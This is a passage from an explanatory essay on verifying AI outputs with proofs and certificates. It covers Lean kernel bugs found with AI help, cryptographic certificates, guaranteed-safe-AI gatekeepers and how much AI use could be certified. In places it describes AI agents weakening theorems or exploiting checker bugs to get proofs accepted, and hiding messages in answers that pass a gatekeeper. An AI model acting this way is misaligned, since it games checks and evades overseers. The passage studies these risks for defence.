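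Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated flaw. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. A single file got past both checkers because the expression it hid from Lean's kernel was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's flaw, and it was fixed a week before Lean's was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both flaws were found then because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

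On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the flaw could also get past comparator. An earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, could not, because it required the supplier's code to run in the same process as the kernel, and comparator runs them in separate processes (*Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

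Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped look for more errors, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. But a later release, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), fixed a flaw that nanoda shared. Both kernels could treat a malformed expression as if it were not a proposition and so skip a safeguard.

The same release fixed a flaw in how the kernel recorded which expressions it had found equal. After finding *a* equal to *b* and *b* equal to *c*, it treated *a* as equal to *c*. Its equality test misses some true equalities, so the result of a comparison could depend on what the kernel had checked before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of a contradiction.

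Another fix corrected a bug in Lean's runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of data so that it can reuse the memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the 32-bit counter could overflow, and an attacker could use the resulting corruption to prove a contradiction. Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

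Claude finished the Fermat proof on August 17, four days before this release. Since the proof is a stored file, anyone with a large enough computer can replay it in the repaired kernel.

### A flaw in compiled code

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked as checked. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the "proof" used a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a text.

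Lean has two versions of this function, a definition in its logic and a faster compiled one. When asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty, by ordinary evaluation, and that it was not empty, by running the compiled code.

The kernel worked as designed. The author had chosen a tactic that turns the result of compiled code into an axiom, and the kernel accepted that axiom like any other. `#print axioms` lists it, so an auditor can detect the problem with one command, but a false proof that exploits a kernel bug can have a normal list of axioms.

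This table compares the flaws.

| Flaw | Where it was | What exposes a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug | Lean's kernel | Comparator |
| Collatz "disproof" | Lean's kernel | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Remembered equalities | Lean's kernel | Nanoda |
| Malformed propositions | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean, another checker |
| Overflowing counter | Lean's runtime | Nanoda |
| Text function | Compiled code | The list of axioms |

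### How much a second kernel adds

Suppose two kernels each accept one in a thousand invalid proofs. If their failures are independent, both accept only one in a million. If each kernel also accepts a tenth of the invalid proofs that the other accepts, both accept one in 10,000. Kernels often share flaws because programmers copy code or make the same mistake. For example, the Collatz flaw also affected lean4lean, whose code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

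These figures are less useful when a prover searches for any file the kernels will accept, even if the kernels' failures are independent. If each invalid proof has a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, about 693,000 different ones give an even chance that at least one gets through. A prover that can exploit a known flaw needs far fewer. The two flaws behind the Collatz proof were unrelated, but its file was designed to trigger both. The risk from such a prover depends on whether there is an invalid proof that all the kernels would accept, and how hard it is to find.

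A person writing an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger one of these bugs by accident, since most of them require strange definitions that the front end would reject. But an AI system trained to get proofs accepted would be rewarded for using a kernel bug if it found one during training.

So far, this worry is hypothetical. Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (December 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. But OpenAI's models have found such bugs when asked, and AI agents already weaken theorems to make them easier to prove. It would be unwise to rely on agents never exploiting bugs for the same purpose.

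### Smaller kernels and verified kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's design is part of the problem because its kernel has too much built in, including nested inductive types. Isabelle constructs such types from a few basic principles, outside its kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. He also questions the value of storing whole proofs for other programs to check. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted.

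Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs found with Selsam's help. That partly answers Paulson, although those bugs came from a deliberate search, not from a theorem that someone had believed. Stored proofs also help because people can recheck them after a repair.

Paulson's argument about size is stronger, and Breitner's work supports it. Breitner wrote a tool that builds any inductive type Lean allows from five simple ones and proves that the construction behaves correctly. Lean's developers are also simplifying the kernel. Someone who cares mainly about soundness could follow Paulson's advice and use HOL Light or HOL4, which have much smaller kernels, but would give up Mathlib.

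Another approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker written in Lean itself, with proofs about parts of it. The checker can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. In the summer of 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types, so it had not exposed the Collatz flaw.

Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel with a complete proof of consistency. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if the set theory is consistent. That assumption is why the proof doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Lean users turned to con-leche to check it.

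Con-leche's proof has its own trusted computing base. The official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is partly circular, though a kernel bug matters only if the proof depends on it. Con-leche also needs Lean's compiler and runtime, which the proof doesn't cover. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A false proof that relied on a runtime error would now have to exploit both Lean's runtime and Rust's.

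Lean ships with both, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all of them. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, lists others, written in languages as different as Rust and assembly. Breitner counted 36 checkers there in December. It is harder to get an invalid proof past many checkers written by different people than past one, but only to the extent that the checkers differ.

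### Bugs beside the proved parts

Most bugs in verified systems have been in or next to the parts that nobody proved. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published results from Csmith, a program that tests compilers on random C programs. It found more than 300 bugs in ordinary compilers. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, it found only a few, all outside the proved parts. One occurred because the model of the processor left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction.

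Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs. None was in the proved protocols. Most were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, while others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

A newer case is lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. In April 2026, the blog kirancodes described two bugs that affected it but did not invalidate the proofs. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime.

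chihchengliang (2026) argues in a blog post that verification doesn't eliminate vulnerabilities but pushes them to the boundary of the verified part, and calls this close to a conservation law. That is good advice about where to look, but Csmith's results don't fit a conservation law. CompCert had far fewer bugs than the other compilers, not the same number in other places.

### Cryptographic certificates

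Cryptographic certificates can be short and can hide private data, whereas a Lean proof can be enormous and its reader sees everything in it. But the certificates have a different trusted computing base. Murdoch Gabbay's *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes using these certificates for the actions of AI agents, such as paying an invoice. The user writes a policy as a logical formula, and a compiler translates it into polynomials. The agent must attach a short proof that its action satisfies these polynomials.

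Gabbay's translation represents "true" as 0 and "false" as any positive number. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², which is 0 only if x and y are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is.

Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only in the exact amount, and only to account 12 or 14. If p is the payment, i the invoice and a the account, the policy becomes

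(p − i)² + (a − 12)²(a − 14)² = 0

Paying the right amount to account 14 gives 0. Paying £10 too much to account 13 gives 100 + 1 = 101, so the action fails.

But if the proof system works modulo 101, then 101 counts as 0 and the bad payment passes. Real systems use much larger primes or work with whole numbers. The compiler still has to make sure that no violation turns into a 0, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

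Longer calculations need intermediate steps. To certify that 2² = 4, the agent supplies a table with the entries 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4. Each entry after the first points to the one before, and the polynomials check that its result is double the previous result. An agent that supplies only the last entry fails, even though that entry is true, because the entries that support it are missing.

The party that checks the certificate can do so without trusting the agent, looking inside it or repeating its calculations, and perhaps without seeing the invoice. But as Gabbay notes, it does have to trust the policy, the compiler and the parameters of the proof system. Some systems create their parameters from a secret number that someone must then destroy, and anyone who keeps a copy can forge proofs. Gabbay's paper is a proposal, and leaves the question of how much computing the proofs require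 to later work.

These systems also need a substitute for the checker's live challenges. In the sumcheck protocol, the checker had to choose each challenge at random after receiving each polynomial. In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir suggested calculating each challenge from the exchange so far with a hash function, which turns any data into a number that looks random. The prover can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later. Halo2, one of the proof systems Gabbay suggests, works this way.

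The hash has to include everything the prover has chosen. If a programmer leaves out the polynomial, the prover can learn the challenge first and then choose a polynomial to suit it, like the 60X + 23 that passed the check for a false sum earlier. In 2022, security researchers disclosed similar mistakes in several proof libraries under the name Frozen Heart.

A prover working alone can also retry in secret. In the earlier example, the true sum was 4 and the dishonest prover claimed 5. There are 101 straight lines that pass the first check for this false sum, and all but one cross the true line at exactly one point. The prover can calculate the hash for each line and use any whose challenge falls on its crossing point. The chance that at least one works is about 63%, whereas a live checker would catch a single attempt about 99% of the time. Practical systems therefore need a soundness error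 so small that even an enormous number of secret attempts would almost certainly fail.

Until recently, most cryptographers thought the method was safe in practice if programmers avoided such mistakes. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard proof system based on sumcheck can fail whatever hash function it uses. They built programs that compute the hash function, which lets a dishonest prover predict the challenges and prove a false output. The attack needs a specially designed program, so an AI agent that is allowed to choose both the program and the proof is more dangerous than one that must satisfy a policy the user wrote.

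Ordinary bugs matter too. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report that their AI auditor found a critical bug in OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. One of OpenVM's libraries accepted a value from the prover without checking that it was of the right kind, so a dishonest prover could forge the result of a test that many cryptographic programs use. The proof system itself was sound, and only programs that used the library were at risk. OpenVM's developers fixed the bug in version 1.6.0, so someone who receives an OpenVM certificate needs to know which version and libraries the program used.

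## Connecting a proof to the physical world

"This AI system will not hurt anyone" is a claim about the physical world, while a proof concerns only mathematical objects. To connect the two, someone has to describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, and no checker can compare that description with reality. Proofs about software already rely on models of processors, and a proof about roads, hospitals or living cells would need a model of something much messier.

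### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

A detailed plan for such proofs comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors. A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety.
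- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It can include a limit on the probability of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave to public deliberation.
- The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

The AI system proposes each action, and the action goes ahead only if the verifier approves it, so the system itself can be as hard to understand as today's neural networks.

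Specifications that concern only a program's input and output, such as the one for sorting, need no world model. The specification "no patient receives a dangerous dose" concerns what happens after the output, so it needs a model of the pump and the patient.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The numbers in different columns aren't comparable.

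| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
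| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Test templates filled in at random |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts | Fuzzing |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also looks at internal states |
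| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

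A sound simplification can omit detail, but it must allow everything that the underlying laws allow. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They would also use different levels within one system, modeling its machinery more strictly than the people around it.

Even at the top level, the verifier's guarantee depends on the other two parts, the world model and the specification. The verifier guarantees that if the world behaves as the model allows, the system will violate the specification with at most a stated probability.

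### Why a better proof may not make the system safer

Let H be the event that the system violates its specification, and M the event that the world model is right about everything the proof relies on. Either M holds or it doesn't, so:

P(H) = P(H and M) + P(H and not M)

The first term equals P(H given M) × P(M), which is at most P(H given M). The second term is at most P(not M). Therefore:

P(H) ≤ P(H given M) + P(not M)

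Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million if its model of the physical world is right, and the model has a one in a hundred chance of being wrong. The probability of harm is then at most 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001. Proving that harm is impossible if the model is right would only lower this bound to 0.01. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would nearly halve it.

The true risk may be much lower than the bound, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If only one model error in a hundred causes harm, the total risk is about one in 10,000. But the one-in-a-hundred figure needs separate evidence, because the proof doesn't cover cases where the model is wrong.

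Evidence about the model of the physical world has to come from experiments, operating records and expert judgement. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in fewer than one in a million independent trials would require about three million trials without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide strong guarantees for AI systems, but their alternative also relies on tests of the world model.

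The chance of a model error also grows with time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a system provably meets its specification in the model, it will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 99% for 100 steps and 90% for 1,000. They suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. This helps only if somebody checks the model between periods, because ten unchecked periods of 100 steps carry the same risk as one of 1,000.

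The bound treats harm as a violation of the specification. If the specification leaves out some kind of harm, the probability of that harm has to be added as a third term.

### A case that fits: a controller with a known operating range

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a water tank, and the level must stay between 100 and 500 cm. The pump adds between 0 and 3 cm a minute, and customers use between 1 and 2 cm a minute. The AI system is a neural network that nobody can verify. Once a minute, a simple program reads the level and decides what controls the pump for the next minute:

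1. From 102 to 498 cm, the AI system chooses the pump speed.
2. Above 498 cm, a backup controller turns the pump off.
3. Below 102 cm, the backup controller runs the pump at full speed.

While the AI system is in control, the level can rise by at most 3 − 1 = 2 cm in a minute and fall by at most 2 cm, so it can't leave the permitted range before the next reading. With the pump off, the level falls by at least 1 cm a minute, and at full speed it rises by at least 1 cm. A tank that starts between 100 and 500 cm therefore stays there, whatever the AI system does. If the sensor can be wrong by 1 cm, the proof still holds as long as the AI system is in control only when the reading is from 103 to 497 cm.

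The world model here consists of the ranges for the pump, the customers and the sensor, and the assumption that the pump obeys commands. The proof doesn't require a forecast of demand or an analysis of the neural network. Engineers can check each assumption with ordinary measurements.

The proof doesn't cover a burst pipe that drains 10 cm a minute or a pump that won't turn off. But a change of more than 2 cm in a minute would show that the model is wrong, and operators could then use an emergency valve. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, together with a trustworthy backup. The guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still holds. Some critics object that a system with a real guarantee wouldn't need monitoring, but that would be true only of an unconditional guarantee.

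The monitor's job is harder in less controlled settings. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that engineers have validated for particular conditions. The vehicle has to detect when visibility or its sensors get worse and work out what that means for safety. Good predictions are not enough for a safety argument, because a learned model may associate poor visibility with more collisions without being able to predict what would happen if visibility dropped during a particular manoeuvre.

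### Objections to the world model

Critics point out that there is no complete set of rules from which to deduce what will happen in biology or society. Even where engineers have good rules, their proofs usually cover only part of a system. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. But about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. At those rates, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

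Defenders reply that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building models that are provably consistent with those laws, but acknowledge that the computation would be immense. Knowing the laws that govern the atoms in a cell doesn't let anyone calculate what the cell will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues' better reply is that a model can be accurate without being precise. The tank model predicts only a range for customers' water use, between 1 and 2 cm a minute. They would treat people in the same way, by requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in a stated set. If a pedestrian can move at up to 3 metres a second in any direction, they will be within 6 metres of their starting point after two seconds. A car that stays outside that circle won't hit them, so its designers don't need to explain why pedestrians move as they do.

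Such caution can rule out nearly all useful behavior. On a crowded street the circles cover the whole road, so a car can meet the specification only by staying parked. With a chatbot, the possible reactions to almost any message include harmful ones, so a cautious verifier would have to block nearly everything. Defenders largely accept this. They recommend the approach for areas with well-established science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Limiting the approach this way answers the objection for those areas but leaves out many of the risks that made people want guarantees.

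Defenders also note that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory helped reduce the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows that imperfect models can save many lives, but it is weaker evidence for formal proof because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

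Missing data is another problem, since even a perfect set of rules can't be used to predict what a system will do without knowing its starting state. When researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would still not record what every cell was doing at a given moment.

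A conservative model can avoid this problem by starting from a range of possible states. The tank proof, for example, holds for any water level between 100 and 500 cm, wherever the individual molecules are. This works only if small uncertainties stay small, but they can compound from step to step, as numerical errors do. Measuring the state again before each step stops them from building up. Defenders therefore propose proofs that cover only the next step or two and confirm that a backup controller could still recover. That suits a tank or a drone, but not a virus or a rumour, because nobody can recall either once it is released.

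Critics of guaranteed safe AI also doubted that AI would help in time, because they expected it to be better at finding proofs than at building models. AI has since become very good at finding proofs, which helps with the first term of the bound. As Dalrymple and colleagues hope, AI could also help with the second term by drafting models and searching for cases where they fail, but people would still have to test the models against the world.

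### Is this the machine in the proof?

A buyer with a valid proof about a machine may still not know whether the proof describes the machine they received. The manufacturer may have changed a chip, or someone may have tampered with the machine in transit. An online chatbot is even harder to check, because a user can't see what is running on the server. Critics conclude that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies may refuse.

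Defenders propose tamper-resistant hardware and digital signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe devices that erase their secret keys when someone opens them, so a tampered device can no longer be verified as genuine. These measures make inspection easier, but somebody still has to confirm that the factory built the device as designed.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Nora Ammann lists among the open challenges how to give an outsider good reason to believe that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question". Ammann is another co-author of the 2024 paper, so even a supporter of the approach accepts that this problem is unsolved.

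### Designing systems so that a proof is possible

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, gives three reasons to doubt formal verification of AI. First, even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and treating its rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. Second, if a proof relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Third, replacing AI agents with verified tools would be uncompetitive and unstable, since anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying it out.

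The objection about parameters doesn't apply to the tank, where the proof covers a simple controller around the neural network. Defenders want to extend this pattern with a version of proof-carrying code, in which a small gatekeeper program checks a proof for each design or action that an untrusted AI system proposes. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because engineers can choose designs they know how to prove safe. They can also choose what to specify. For example, they can specify the distance a car must keep from a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

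An answer that passes the gatekeeper could still contain a hidden message. If a task has a million acceptable answers, the AI system's choice among them can carry nearly 20 bits of information. Defenders suggest also requiring a proof that only one answer is acceptable. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have a single acceptable answer, but a looser limit on the number of answers would still help.

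The objection about moving the problem is mostly right, as the two-term bound shows. Moving it can still be worthwhile if the new problem is easier, as when engineers have to measure a pump rather than understand a neural network. Threat modelling is also part of writing a good world model, so the two methods don't compete as much as the talk suggests.

The objection about agents is harder to answer because a gatekeeper can stop an AI system from using a particular power station or laboratory, but not from acting through equipment that has no gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds, like Dalrymple and colleagues, supports formal verification as one of several safety methods, so they disagree mainly about how much verification can achieve.

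### A case that does not fit: whether a DNA sequence is harmful

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is screening laboratories' orders for machine-made DNA, because a malicious customer might order something dangerous. Their specification rules out sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and their world model describes "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". An AI system would verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a chosen limit.

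The tank's world model consists of a few ranges that engineers can measure, but nobody has a comparable model of disease. Whether a DNA sequence is harmful depends on what it produces, which cells it reaches, how the body responds and what people do with it. In 2022, researchers made a major advance by simulating 20 minutes in the life of a cell with a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion much more complicated cells, and an illness can last for years. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

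Defenders suggest a cautious substitute for simulating the body. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so a program could compare every protein a sequence encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might allow entry. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and it would miss sequences that cause harm in other ways, such as by making bacteria produce a poison. It also depends on predictions of how proteins interact, and errors in those predictions belong to the second term of the bound.

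Another proposal avoids the biological question by having a safety board approve a list of sequences and engineers prove that the machine makes nothing else. This proof needs no model of the human body because it concerns only the machine. The board would still have to judge what is safe, including what customers could do by combining approved sequences, and new research would have to wait for its approval. But if the hardware matches the model used in the proof, the proof would prevent an AI system from using persuasion or hacking to get around the board's decision.

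Dalrymple and colleagues list other claims of this kind, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that AI chips work only in a certain place or for a limited time. These claims concern hardware and access instead of outcomes. They are easier to state exactly and remain useful when nobody can predict everything an AI system might do. But a proof that an off switch works doesn't ensure that someone will use it in time.

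### What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme has changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The programme aimed to build a gatekeeper for AI systems and try it on practical problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

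ARIA then changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper and moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

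In early 2026, ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a less risky way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not openly release high-risk models, but they did. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

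ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, requires teams applying for further grants to state the attacks and assumptions that their proofs cover. A separate team will then attack each verified system. This is a good way to test the second term of the bound, because an attack that succeeds despite a valid proof reveals a wrong assumption or a gap in the specification.

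Proofs also have a better record in cybersecurity than in physical safety. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. This is strong evidence that proofs can help keep hackers out of such systems, but it doesn't show that the systems are physically safe.

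Some work on physical systems continues. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun testing AI tools with companies. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the projects on the underlying theory as finished and others as still active. But in early December 2026, the programme's main page reported no AI controlling a physical system under a certified guarantee.

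That doesn't show the approach fails for physical systems, because ARIA dropped the funding round that would have tested it more widely. Ammann still hopes to move from software to areas such as energy and medical devices. The programme ends in late 2027, and as of May 2026 ARIA had not decided whether to open another round for applications before then.

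## Estimating how much can be certified, and labelling the rest

The examples so far come mostly from mathematics, software and engineering, where certificates work best. People mostly ask AI systems for other things, such as explanations, letters and advice. AI companies publish data on what people ask for, but they sort it by topic or type of output, not by whether the answers could be certified. The data therefore allow only a rough estimate of the certifiable share, which depends heavily on how much weight each kind of answer is given.

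### Three groups of claims

For this purpose, claims fall into three groups:

- Fully formal claims concern only things with exact definitions. They include theorems, a solver's result that no timetable meets a list of constraints, and properties of a program on a stated model of a machine.
- Some claims are formal once someone grants the inputs. "You owe £3,000 in tax" follows from the tax rules if the income figure is right, and "this expense is within company policy" follows from the policy if the receipt is genuine.
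- Forecasts, diagnoses, advice and judgements of taste are not formal.

Rewording a claim can move it from one group to another. For example, "this is the best route to the airport" becomes a formal claim if it is changed to "this is the shortest route on this map". A diagnosis may also contain a smaller claim from the second group, for example that a blood pressure reading is above a guideline's limit. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain can't have a certificate, although anyone can check later how often it rained after such forecasts.

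### What people use AI systems for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations on consumer accounts. By July 2025, more than 70% of use was unrelated to work, and technical help, which includes programming, had fallen from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% in a year.

Newer figures suggest the same. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share of consumer messages declined steadily until at least December 2025. The fastest-growing use is multimedia, which OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts at 7.8% of messages. Whether a picture is good is usually a matter of taste. But OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that these figures leave out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so they understate technical use.

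The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index is more useful here because it sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Anthropic (2026) found that conversational outputs, such as explanations and guidance, made up about a third of conversations, and written work, such as reports and presentations, about another third. Code and technical work made up about a sixth. These figures also leave out Claude Code, a coding agent.

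### A rough estimate

Suppose a conversation counts as certifiable if its main claim could have a certificate. Two assumptions then turn Anthropic's figures into an estimate:

1. Between a quarter and all of the conversations that produce code or technical work have a fully formal main claim.
2. Between 5% and 30% of the other conversations have a main claim that is formal once someone grants the inputs.

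Both ranges are guesses. The upper end of the first is generous, because the main claim about an app is often that it does what the user wanted, which nobody has written down exactly. The upper end of the second would require nearly a third of all letters, explanations and advice to depend mainly on a rule or a calculation.

Code and technical work makes up about 17% of conversations, so the fully formal share is between 4% and 17%. The second group adds between 5% and 30% of the remaining 83%, which is 4% to 25% of all conversations. The total is between 8% and 42%. If technical help is instead 5% of conversations, as it is for ChatGPT, the same assumptions give a total between 6% and 34%.

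In these totals, a request for a recipe has the same weight as a question about a drug dose. The table gives the estimate from Anthropic's data under other weightings.

| Weighting | Fully formal | Formal once inputs are granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation counts equally | 4–17% | 4–25% | 8–42% |
| Code and technical work counts three times as much | 9–38% | 3–19% | 12–56% |
| One conversation in 20 is advice that counts 20 times as much | 2–9% | 5–27% | 7–36% |
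| One conversation in 20 is code that counts 20 times as much | 14–57% | 2–13% | 16–70% |

The second row is an attempt to weight by economic value. Anthropic found that work conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens (units of text processed or generated) as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. More valuable work tends to use more tokens, but with large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

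Weighting by value raises another problem in scientific research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions in a study of research use. A certificate could cover much of the calculation once someone vouches for the data. But the scientists surveyed for the study considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results, and those are much harder to certify.

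The last two rows both weight by possible harm, but from different sources. Someone worried about hackers will give most weight to code, where proofs can rule out whole classes of attack, while someone worried about medical mistakes will give most weight to advice. The second worry may be growing, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing tasks at work.

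The share also varies by date. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Many tax questions belong to the second group, so more answers could have had certificates that day.

Under equal weighting, at least 58% of conversations fall outside both formal groups, even with generous assumptions. People would want certificates for only some of the rest, because few need a proof that a spreadsheet formula is right.

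### Answers in which a model supplies the facts

Many important answers mix all three groups, and a certificate can cover part of such an answer, as in the patent-analysis system mentioned earlier. A patent defines an invention by a list of features, and a product normally infringes only if it has every feature. In *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, a machine-learning system separates the features, looks for each in the product's documentation, and scores each match from 0 to 1. Lean then checks the calculation that combines the scores into a coverage figure between 0% and 100%.

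Suppose a patent has three equally important features that don't depend on one another, and the system scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The coverage is their average, 80%. If the product actually lacks the third feature, its score should have been 0, the coverage should have been 57%, and the product doesn't infringe in the ordinary sense. Lean would still accept a proof that coverage is 80%, because the scores are inputs to the proof.

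The certificate can distract from the legal question, because a product with 19 of 20 equally weighted features could have 95% coverage without infringing.

The paper states that Lean has checked the main coverage calculation, but that the correctness arguments for most of the other analyses, such as whether a company is free to sell a product, are informal sketches. The only case study uses an invented memory module, so there was no court decision to compare the result with.

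### Catching contradictions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, by the same author, extends the approach to AI answers in general. In one example, a medical system recommends a drug and reports 95% support for the recommendation. The system states that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's permitted range, but the official drug label, which it retrieved, contradicts this. A score that counts only supporting evidence does not show the contradiction.

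The proposed remedy has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the answer into separate claims, and each claim gets a weight.
2. Another model compares each claim with the retrieved passages and scores how strongly each passage supports or contradicts it.
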